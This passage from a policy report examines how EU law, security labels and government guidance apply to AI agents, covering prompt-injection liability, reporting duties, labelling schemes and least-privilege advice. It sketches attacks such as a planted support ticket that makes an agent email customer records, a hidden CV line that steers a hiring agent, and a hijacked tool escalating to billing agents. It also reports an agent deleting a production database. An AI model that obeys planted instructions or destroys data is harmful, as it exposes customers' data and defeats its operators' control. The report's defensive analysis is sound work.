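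Annex I requires manufacturers to design products to "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". Every mailbox, web page and extension that an agent uses gives attackers another way in. A provider would struggle to justify shipping a support agent with 40 tools switched on if its advertised tasks needed only five. Annex I also requires measures to reduce the impact of an incident, which gives legal support for restricting an agent's credentials and spending.

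A provider can't avoid these duties by accepting the risk on its customers' behalf. Under the guidance, it can't cite cost, commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk to show that it has dealt with a danger adequately. Schutzwerk gives the example that telling users in a manual to "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace authentication. By the same reasoning, a provider that advertises an agent for reading customers' tickets couldn't avoid these duties by warning users to give it only trusted text.

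### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If instructions in a ticket can make an agent email the customer table to a stranger, that flaw seems to meet both definitions. A recital in the Act on high-risk AI systems also mentions "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks".

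A provider would still have to protect the shop's records if it argued that the recital covers only high-risk systems and that prompt injection is a feature of a product meant to follow instructions in ordinary language. The Act lets a manufacturer set aside a requirement that is incompatible with the nature of its product, but the manufacturer must justify this and deal with any remaining risk in another way, such as limiting what the product is for.

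The word "known" is harder to apply. Attackers had some success against every model in the Gray Swan competition. If a general susceptibility to hidden instructions counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, selling any agent that reads email might be illegal.

A more workable reading would treat each practical route to serious harm in a particular product as a separate vulnerability. If the provider knew that a planted ticket could make the agent send customer records to an outside address, it would have to close that route before sale. It could do so by restricting where the agent can send records, even though it couldn't stop the model from being fooled. If a planted ticket could only make the agent state the wrong delivery date, the risk would be much smaller, and the provider might be allowed to accept it.

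The guidance partly supports this approach. Orrick explains that manufacturers don't have to eliminate every risk, but must address the remaining risks well enough to meet the requirements. If the available measures can't do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For a general assistant that reads its owner's mail, holds private data and can write to anyone, this could mean removing one of those abilities or requiring approval for risky messages.

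### Reporting an attack

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. Suppose a thief uses a planted ticket to steal records through an installed support agent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the manufacturer must send:

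- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
- a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available.

For a severe incident, the final report is due within one month. Manufacturers submit reports through a single online platform to a national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Schutzwerk, the reporting period starts once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that attackers have exploited its own product. A published attack that nobody has used in practice, such as the research demonstration against Supabase, wouldn't trigger this duty.

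The reporting duty covers products already on sale and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. The scope of this exemption again depends on what counts as a single vulnerability. If all prompt injection in a product counts as one, a provider that saw such an attack in August 2026 might never have to report another. The provider would have to report a new method of stealing records if each route to harm counts separately.

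A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability in a third-party model or other third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. It must still handle the vulnerability and normally tell the component's maker. A model's maker may be able to train it to resist the attack, but the manufacturer can usually act sooner by switching off the affected tool.

### Which class an agent belongs to

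The Act classifies products as ordinary, important or critical, and divides important products into classes I and II. This classification determines who may assess a product before sale. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it depends on the product's core function, not on every feature it contains. Orrick adds that regulators can use promotional material as well as technical documents to identify that function.

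The Commission's regulation on the categories, reproduced in Springlex (2025), gives the example of a news app with a built-in browser, which does not make the app a browser for assessment. A support agent that can open web pages would probably also remain an ordinary product, while a browser that comes with an agent would still be assessed as a browser.

| Software | Likely class | Who assesses its security |
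|---|---|---|
| Support or coding agent sold for installation | Ordinary | The provider |
| Web browser with an agent inside | Important, class I | The provider if it fully applies a suitable standard, otherwise an outside body |
| Virtual assistant sold mainly to run a smart home | Important, class I | As for a browser |
| Software that manages privileged access | Important, class I | As for a browser |
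| Container software used to sandbox agents | Important, class II | An outside body |

The Act's virtual assistant category covers smart home assistants. A general assistant that can switch on the lights might belong there if its provider advertises it mainly for running a home, but an accounting agent wouldn't. The privileged-access category covers products whose core function is controlling who gets powerful credentials. A credential broker that issues an administrator's key probably belongs there, but a coding agent that only uses the key doesn't.

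A provider could therefore assess its own agent, even one that could delete a company's database, while the maker of the broker that limits the agent's access might need an outside assessor. Stricter checks on the broker make sense because one flaw in it could expose every agent that relies on it. Self-assessment is harder to defend when the agent holds equally powerful credentials and reads text from strangers.

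The Commission can change the list of important products without a new Act. One ground for listing a product is that its function could disrupt or damage many other products. An agent with administrator access to a company's servers could meet that criterion. A new category based on both privileged access and exposure to untrusted content would cover such an agent but not an assistant that only summarises documents.

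According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide, important products offered commercially as open source may use the lighter procedures for ordinary products. The provider of an open-source broker could therefore do its own assessment if it published the technical documentation. This would help volunteer projects that can't afford commercial brokers.

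### Standards, older versions and fines

Harmonised standards are meant to turn Annex I's broad duties into detailed requirements. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements it covers. By 27 July 2026 the Commission had cited none for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Until it cites one for browsers, a browser with a built-in agent will generally need an outside assessor, unless the Commission provides another recognised specification or scheme.

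In August, ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first finished standard appeared on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). It sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support, and more than 30 other standards are in preparation.

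These standards may arrive too late to help some manufacturers. A draft timetable from July sets deadlines of 31 December 2026 for standards on particular kinds of product and 30 October 2027 for the last general standards, six weeks before the main duties begin. Agents have no product category of their own, so their providers will depend on the general standards, which may not cover details such as how an agent should handle a planted instruction.

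A product placed on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the Act's main requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. All copies of a software version count as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version, so a provider could release an agent in November 2027 and still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting Annex I. Orrick adds that even a substantial modification doesn't oblige the manufacturer to bring the whole of such a product into compliance. Few agents will go two years without new features, but the rule gives providers a reason to release early.

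The maximum fine for breaching Annex I or the manufacturer's main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €600 million. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for giving regulators misleading information. Micro and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Regulators can also order a manufacturer to withdraw or recall a product, which may matter more than a fine to a start-up that sells only one agent. Consumer groups will be able to bring collective actions over breaches from December 2027. The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation separately.

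### Extra duties for high-risk agents

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's support agent wouldn't normally qualify, but an agent that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview probably would.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A CV with a hidden line telling a hiring agent to recommend the candidate would be such an input.

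The AI Act also covers hosted systems. A recruitment agent that a company uses only through a web browser would fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act but would still have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act. The gap therefore mainly affects hosted agents that aren't high-risk, including support agents that hold customers' addresses.

An installed high-risk agent would have to comply with both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The AI Act's assessment procedure usually applies. But if the AI Act would allow self-assessment for a product that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, the provider must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for the security requirements,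 so it can't use the AI Act to avoid an outside security assessment.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use, such as recruitment agents, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery. Article 15 would then apply to recruitment agents nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties take effect.

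European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18282, a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, to give Article 15 of the AI Act more detail. Nannini and colleagues argue that such a standard has to require limits on an agent's privileges that are enforced outside the model. If prEN 18282 required only tests of the model's behaviour, a recruitment agent could pass them and still be able to send every applicant's CV to a stranger.

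### Whether a one-time assessment stays valid

A product can become less secure after its assessment even if nobody changes it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has made this problem serious enough to undermine the Cyber Resilience Act. The paper covers AI as a tool for attacking other products, such as cameras and robots. It explicitly leaves aside agents as regulated products and the question of whether prompt injection fits the Act. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops AI tools for attack and defence and could gain from the continuous testing the paper recommends.

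According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Act depends on four assumptions:

- finding flaws takes scarce human skill;
- a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale;
- attacks are rare enough to stand out;
- manufacturers can fix flaws about as fast as people find them.

Manufacturers could cope with more AI-generated reports of flaws by dealing with the most dangerous first. But if AI also lets anyone easily find a hidden flaw the week after an assessment, buyers can learn little about the product's present security from a statement that it had no known flaws. The manufacturer would not need a new assessment, because it hasn't modified the product.

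Among 3,549 vulnerabilities with known working attacks, the median time from disclosure to an attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These figures exclude the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. The decline also began before capable AI agents existed, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, so AI can't explain all of it. In an August 2025 contest, however, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software at an average cost of about $152 per task.

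The Act imposes continuing duties that the paper's description of a "one-and-done certificate" understates. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and supply security updates without delay. They must also test their products regularly. Orrick explains that manufacturers can't just repeat the same tests, but must review whether new threats call for new ones. A provider that ignored a much stronger method of prompt injection for a year would probably breach this duty, even if its original assessment had been perfect.

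An update can also require a new assessment if it substantially modifies the product. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or raises its security risk in ways the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. The recitals give the example of an application that gains a new way to enter data. An agent that starts reading a new source of outside text or gains a refund tool closely resembles this example. A security fix usually doesn't count as substantial, so the provider can make it without waiting for a new assessment.

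Changing the language model is harder to judge. If the provider's original assessment covered model changes and set tests for them, a routine replacement might not be a substantial modification. A provider could abuse this by claiming to have foreseen "any future model or tool", so a regulator should accept the claim only if the assessment identified the risks of each kind of change and the measures to control them.

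Mayoral-Vilches is right that changes outside the product don't trigger a new assessment. In the September tests, a better attacker made Claude Opus 5 far easier to hijack, though the model had not changed. The Act would require a provider using that model to respond with testing and updates, but not to repeat the formal assessment. For most agents, repeating it would add little outside scrutiny because the provider would do the assessment itself.

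The fourth assumption is the weakest for agents. An update can often fix a camera's flaw completely, but an agent's provider may have no complete fix for prompt injection. Updates can still limit the damage by narrowing the agent's permissions or removing a tool.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous assessment, in which AI agents repeatedly attack and defend a product. In the paper's controlled tests, the company's defence system cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Because the tests covered only two robots and used the company's own product, they don't show how well the method would work on a support agent. A defending agent would also need access to the systems it protects, and attackers might try to hijack it.

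Another of the paper's proposals would be easier to adopt. Regulators could publish and regularly update a minimum standard for the attacker a product must withstand. For agents, the standard could specify how strong the tester's automated attacker must be, how many attempts it gets and which harmful actions it must try to cause. Providers would then have to retest when the standard changed, even if their agents had not. At present, the CE mark on an agent doesn't show when the provider last tested it.

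## Security labels

Security labels are designed to help buyers compare products, such as a shop choosing between two AI support agents. The CE mark wouldn't help with that choice, because every product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act carries it. Singapore has labelled connected devices since 2020. The United States adopted rules for a label in March 2024 but still has no labelled products on sale. Buyers respond to device labels in experiments, but agents change too often for a printed label to stay accurate.

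### How a label could change a market

A label is supposed to improve security in four steps:

1. The maker or a laboratory checks a product against published requirements.
2. The scheme reduces the result to a mark that a shopper can understand in seconds.
3. Some buyers choose the marked product or pay more for it.
4. Other makers lose sales and improve their products to earn the mark.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* explains that manufacturers don't make information about their devices' security readily available, so consumers can't choose the safer ones. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. The label gives the seller of a good product a way to prove its quality.

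The fourth step depends on whether the label earns back its cost. Suppose a company sells 50,000 cameras a year at a profit of $8 each, and would have to spend $40,000 a year on tests and security improvements to earn the label. It would recover that money by selling 5,000 more cameras a year, a rise of 10%, or by charging 80 cents more for each one. If buyers ignore the label, the company loses $40,000 a year.

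Even a label that every buyer understands does little for outsiders, such as the owners of websites that hijacked cameras attack.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's label shows one to four stars. The table combines the requirements from two of the agency's guides, *CLS(IoT) for Consumers* and *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds | Laboratory work |
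|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates | None |
| 2 | All mandatory security requirements of international standards | None |
| 3 | Attention to security throughout development | Automated search of the software for known critical flaws and malware |
| 4 | Resistance to common attacks | Penetration test, in which testers try to break in |

Singapore's scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least Level 1. The government plans to raise the minimum for home routers to Level 2 by 2027. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) explains that attackers can use a router to reach other devices in the home or attack other systems. Buyers' preferences alone wouldn't prevent a router from doing unusual harm to outsiders, so Singapore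 makes the label compulsory.

By March 2026 the agency had received applications for over 1,000 products, according to *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026). The agency's public register, the *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product list, had 516 entries after its February 2026 additions. Expired labels, refusals or pending applications could explain the gap, but the agency's totals don't separate them.

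The totals are also weak evidence of voluntary demand. The ten newest entries in that register were all Wi-Fi routers, which can't be sold in Singapore without a label. Nine of them had Level 2 when the law required only Level 1. The scheme's designers would hope to see products exceed the minimum, but all nine were made by Asus.

Singapore judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels and public awareness of the label, according to an article in Cybersecurity Magazine. These figures can show that makers and buyers are paying attention. To show that the label reduces attacks, Singapore would need to compare how often labelled and unlabelled devices are infected.

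Mutual recognition makes a label more useful to a manufacturer, because one set of tests can count in several countries. Singapore has made such arrangements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the UK and Japan, although Finland ended its own label in July 2025. Since January 2026, a device with a Singapore label has counted as meeting the UK's PSTI rules, under an agreement described in *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. A device that meets the UK rules still needs an application for a Singapore label, but the application for Level 1 is simpler. South Korea requires laboratory tests at every level, so Singapore treats the middle Korean level as equivalent to its own Level 3 (*Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany*).

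### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, created a voluntary label on 14 March 2024 by adopting *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). Private bodies called label administrators will decide which products may carry the label. One of them, the lead administrator, also recommends standards and test procedures to the FCC.

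The FCC chose the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator on 4 December 2024. It also conditionally approved 11 label administrators, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026). News emerged in June 2025 that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had ordered a review of UL and other administrators over possible ties to China, including test sites there. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, replied that the FCC could simply require UL to test elsewhere.

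UL withdrew as lead administrator of the FCC's cyber label program on 19 December 2025, saying it had delivered "many of the foundational elements" of the role. Nextgov/FCW reported in *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* that it was unclear whether the review had influenced the decision. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez had already questioned the need to pause the program over UL's ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*.

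On 13 April 2026 the FCC gave the job to the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026)). In August it conditionally approved two more administrators, but *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) stated that no conditionally approved administrator could yet authorise a label. The FCC first has to adopt the standards and test procedures. The administrators then have six months to obtain accreditation, and must also sign a trademark agreement before they can accept applications.

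On 27 October 2026, the FCC asked for comments by 23 December on the remaining details of its Cyber Trust Mark program. These include the label's design, checks on products already on sale, and what happens when an administrator withdraws (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of interested parties wanted makers to renew their certification every five years, but the FCC's security bureau prefers three because threats change quickly. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

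Unlike Singapore's star ratings, the US mark has only one level. Grace Burkard of ioXt told Collins (2026), in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, that this makes the mark easy to recognise, and that laboratories will test a product's mobile app and cloud services as well as the device. The mark should therefore provide stronger evidence than Singapore's Level 1, but it will cost more to earn. It also gives makers no reason to improve a product further once they have qualified. Stars do give them a reason, but shoppers have to learn that a one-star router has met only the most basic requirements.

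### Whether buyers respond

Shoppers care about security for some products and not others. Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested a device label in interviews with 24 people and a survey of 200. Respondents considered security and privacy important in a home camera or smart thermostat but not in a smart toothbrush, according to *Security Update Labels* (2019). The researchers asked people directly how much security mattered to them, so respondents could easily have exaggerated its importance.

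*Security Update Labels* used conjoint analysis, in which participants choose between products that differ in several ways at once and researchers calculate how much each feature affected the choices. This makes it harder for participants to exaggerate a feature's importance. Among more than 1,400 participants, the date until which the maker guaranteed security updates accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, depending on how risky people thought the type of product was. The promised speed of fixes accounted for 7% to 25%.

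*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) summarises two later studies. In one, 1,371 online participants rated facts that a label might contain. They generally recognised which ones meant more risk, but their willingness to buy didn't always change accordingly. In the other, 180 participants were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better security and privacy. They placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, mainly because they found it inconvenient. Many of the best protections for agents also inconvenience users, so a label may do little to sell them.

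In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the information, but a shopper comparing 30 cameras online might never look for it. The participants were also choosing consumer devices for themselves, so the results don't show how a shopkeeper would choose an AI support agent that handles other people's data.

### Why agents are harder to label

The US Cyber Trust Mark excludes most agents. According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, it covers devices that are mainly for consumers, use radio signals, and have a sensor or a part that acts on the physical world. A smart speaker with a built-in agent could qualify, and the tests would cover the cloud service it needs. But the rules exclude third-party components beyond the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer rents its language model from another company, the mark might not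 cover the model, which is the component that hidden instructions can manipulate.

A new scheme could include agents but would have to reach very different users. People download OpenClaw and many of its rivals for free, so a label would earn a volunteer project nothing extra to pay for tests. Large companies have security staff who can read a full audit report and would learn little from a label. A label would be most useful to a small business, such as the shop, that pays for its agent and has nobody to evaluate it.

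Labels on agents would also go out of date much faster. Singapore's labels last for up to three years. A provider that changes its agent every two weeks would release about 78 versions in that time. Certificates have the same problem, but a buyer can check the audit report for its date and scope, which a star rating doesn't show.

A label on the product also can't show how much access the deployer has granted. Two identical support agents with different credentials are not equally secure, whereas two identical cameras are about equally secure in homes with similar networks.

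Star ratings for resistance to hijacking would be especially misleading because a model's rating would depend on which attacker the tester had, as the September 2026 tests showed. Levels based on features an inspector can check would last longer. One star could mean safe default settings, two could add limited-access credentials that expire, and three could add a design that prevents outside text from triggering serious harm.

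### What an agent label could contain

*Ask the Experts* (2020) examined which facts belong on a device label. The researchers questioned 22 privacy and security specialists in three rounds, then interviewed 15 people who had bought connected devices. They identified 47 factors, too many to fit on a package, so their prototype label put the main facts on the package and the rest online.

An agent label could use the same structure. The example below is for a fictional support agent, and its first layer would fit on a download page or in a shop's account settings.

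| Fact | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Default permissions | Reads orders and drafts replies; refunds are off |
| Access needed | Read-only, for one customer's record and orders at a time |
| Untrusted content | Customers' tickets and attachments |
| Widest access tested | The whole order table, read-only |
| Last test | 3 November 2026, version 4.2: passed all permission tests; hijacked in 6 of 2,000 attempts |
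| Support period | Security updates until 31 December 2028 |

The entries on permissions, access and untrusted content are most useful together, because the label could show a warning whenever they together describe Willison's "lethal trifecta". If the shop has given its agent more than the widest access tested, such as permission to change orders, the test result doesn't apply to that agent.

The second layer would give the details a specialist needs to interpret the test, such as the attacker's strength, the number of distinct attacks, and the model and filters in use. The support period is the easiest entry to adopt because UK law already requires device makers to publish one.

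An attacker would learn little from this information that they couldn't learn from a trial account. Most of it is also cheap to provide, because only the test result has to come from an outside body.

When a label is voluntary, buyers can't tell whether a product without one is unsafe or its provider just never applied. *Security Update Labels* therefore proposes a compulsory label, on which a maker that guarantees no updates has to say so. The same rule could apply to any commercially sold agent that reads untrusted content and uses production credentials. A provider could still sell an untested agent, but would have to disclose on the label that it was never tested.

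### A live register

A printed label can't be updated when the facts about a product change, and the meaning of the label can also change. When Singapore announced its scheme, two stars meant that the maker had followed the principles of security by design, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore announces IoT cybersecurity labeling scheme*. That requirement is now part of Level 3, and two stars mean that the product meets the mandatory parts of international standards.

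Singapore and the US partly solve this with online records. Singapore's register gives each product's level, issue date and expiry date. The US mark will come with a QR code that leads to a public registry, which the FCC describes as "dynamic, decentralized" in its final rule (2024). For a camera, the online record supplements the mark on the box, but agent software has no box, so the online record could serve as the label.

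It could work like this:

1. The provider adds an entry for each new version before customers receive it.
2. The entry shows "not yet tested" until an outside tester adds a result.
3. The agent's control panel looks up the version it is running and shows the owner the entry.
4. If a tester finds a serious new attack, the entry changes and every affected owner gets a warning.

Step 4 is the main advantage over a printed mark, because it covers agents that become less safe without changing. The panel should download the whole register instead of looking up one version, because a lookup would show the register's operator who was running outdated software. Owners also need a way to check the entry themselves, since a compromised agent could display a false one. The FCC is considering a similar protection against counterfeit labels, under which every QR code would link to an address hosted by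 the government.

With a hosted agent, the shop can't see which version is running and has to trust what the provider tells it. Signed records such as those in TRACE could confirm the version, if the provider's servers support them.

The register would also need a long-term operator. The FCC doesn't intend to spend federal money on its scheme and expects the label administrators to share the lead administrator's costs. The first lead administrator left after a year. An abandoned register could be worse than none, because old test results would still look current. To prevent this, each entry could expire automatically unless the provider and the tester confirmed it every three months.

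## Government purchasing conditions and official guidance

A security label only works if buyers pay attention to it. A government can go further by refusing to buy insecure products or barring its staff from using them. The United States has had such a rule for connected devices since December 2022, but auditors found that most agencies had not finished listing their devices properly. For AI agents, governments have mainly published advice, which has little force until a contract includes it or a regulator or court relies on it.

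### The US rule for connected devices

The U.S. Congress' *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* (2020) uses the government's own spending to raise security standards. It works in five steps:

1. NIST publishes standards for the devices that federal agencies own or control, including minimum security requirements.
2. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, brings agencies' security policies into line with those standards.
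3. An agency's chief information officer reviews the contract for a device.
4. If the officer finds that using the device would prevent the agency from complying, the agency may not buy it, renew the contract or use it.
5. The head of the agency can waive the ban for national security, for research, or because other effective methods protect the device.

The ban covers use as well as purchase, so it can apply to a camera installed in 2016, which the password bans could not. It also applies to small contracts. But an agency may buy a device unless its officer finds a problem, so the ban has no effect on devices that nobody reviews.

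The Act does not cover agents because it describes a connected device as having a sensor or a part that acts on the physical world. It also places no direct duties on private companies, although IAPP's *Congress passes new IoT cybersecurity law* suggested that they might adopt its requirements as a benchmark.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2022, shortly before the ban took effect, GAO found that OMB had not yet set up the waiver process and warned that agencies might act inconsistently without it.

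OMB later told agencies to list their connected devices by the end of September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) reports that nine of 23 agencies expected to miss the deadline. Six agencies reported granting waivers, but officials at five of them later told GAO they should not have reported any. OMB had not checked these reports and had given Congress the wrong figures.

Two years after the deadline, agencies had made only some progress. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 of 22 agencies had made an inventory, 11 were maintaining theirs, and ten had recorded all the required details, such as each device's software version. Only seven had done all three. Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities. OMB had not issued updated guidance for the 2026 fiscal year, so agencies had no current timetable.

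No agency had reported a waiver by September 2026, but that doesn't mean every device met NIST's standards. Seven agencies had no inventory of their devices, so they could hardly know whether those devices complied. The audits tracked paperwork rather than break-ins, so they can't show whether the Act made federal devices harder to hijack.

Agents would be harder to list than cameras because an employee can install a free agent on a work laptop in minutes, without a contract for the chief information officer to review. The list would also have to record which credentials each agent holds, which can change within hours.

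### American work on agents

The US government has so far asked more questions about agents than it has answered. In its January 2026 request for information, NIST set aside ordinary software flaws and concentrated on three risks that come from the model:

- attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, including indirect prompt injection;
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model;
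- harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

NIST also asked how to restrict the systems an agent can reach, and how far companies can already undo an agent's unwanted actions. PocketOS needed to undo such an action when its agent deleted the production database. The replies to NIST will inform voluntary guidelines, according to its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

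In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative itself doesn't require anything of providers. Booth published design principles on agent security and identity in October.

NIST's planned "control overlays" could have more practical effect. Federal agencies already have to choose protections for their computer systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system, and NIST has proposed one for single agents and another for agents that work together. Agencies and their auditors already know how to use the catalogue, so they could apply an agent overlay without waiting for a new law.

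On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. It should help officials and providers use the same words for the same attacks, but it doesn't list required product settings.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) issued joint advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would probably rule out the shop's support agent, because it handles customers' addresses.

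One of the agencies' examples describes an agent much like that one. An organisation uses it to sort support tickets and look up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling tool without properly reviewing its privileges, and the organisation's software checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can then use account functions that should need a new check for every request, and can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A credential broker that checks each call would block much of this attack if its rules were narrow enough.

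The advice on privileges is that each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

The advice on defaults is much vaguer. Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies mainly discuss what happens when something goes wrong, such as having the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They recommend "safe defaults" elsewhere, but don't specify, for example, that a control panel should accept only local connections, so an inspector could not use this advice to pass or fail OpenClaw's Docker setup.

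The agencies recommend input checks and prompt-injection filters for untrusted content, but expect them to help only partly. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. The Gray Swan results are another reason for buyers not to rely on filters alone.

The agencies also recommend addressing the inventory problem with a trusted registry of agents, regular comparisons with the agents actually running, and no access for unregistered agents. Federal agencies could neglect their device lists because unlisted cameras kept working, but an unregistered agent would stop working until somebody registered it. The registry would not catch an agent that logs in with an employee's password, which is another reason to ban shared logins.

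### Finnish and Chinese advice

Finland's Traficom, which wrote its guidance with the National Emergency Supply Agency, starts by asking whether an organisation needs an agent at all. Older statistical methods are often better for forecasting or sorting data, and they can't send customer data to an attacker. If the organisation does need an agent, Traficom advises it to decide the right level of autonomy case by case. It warns that an agent with unrestricted command-line access may overwrite or delete files, and recommends checking on an agent that takes too many steps. The guidance includes an appendix on procurement, which public bodies can use as a starting point for their purchasing conditions.

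In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that poorly configured OpenClaw installations could expose their owners to attacks, and told organisations to check whether theirs were reachable from the internet. In March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, said the software's default security was weak. It advised users to keep the management port off the internet, isolate the agent in a container, avoid storing credentials as plain text and install skills only from trusted sources. Bloomberg reported the same month that the authorities had moved to stop state-run companies and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers.

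| Source | Defaults | Privileges | Untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US request for information | No question about default settings | Cites least privilege as existing good practice and asks how to restrict access | Names indirect prompt injection as a risk and asks which defences are mature |
| Five Eyes | Stop and ask a person when uncertain | Separate identities, minimum access, credentials that expire with the job | Input checks and filters, with human approval for high-impact actions |
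| Finland | Judge autonomy case by case | Match autonomy to the harm an error could do | Treats prompt injection as a typical threat |
| China, on OpenClaw | Keep the management port off the internet | Isolate the agent and protect its credentials | Warns of hidden instructions in web pages; trusted skills only |

The agreement on privileges is the most striking result, because these governments disagree about much else in AI policy. Researchers and companies agree too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents, in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A purchasing rule on privileges would therefore probably not conflict with advice from elsewhere.

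Purchasing conditions and official guidance are least precise about default settings, except in China, where officials were writing about one product, OpenClaw. Advice about a named product is easy to follow and check, but it can become outdated when the product's defaults change, as OpenClaw's have. A rule would last longer if it applied to every agent and specified the required result, such as "the agent does not respond to strangers on the network".

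### How advice becomes binding

This advice carries no penalty for providers that ignore it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Advice can create such incentives in three ways.

A government can make official guidance legally binding on a vendor by writing it into a purchase contract. A vendor that doesn't follow the guidance then risks losing the contract. For example, a standard clause in US defence contracts required contractors that handle sensitive defence information to follow NIST SP 800-171 by the end of 2017. A contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid may also have to pay three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

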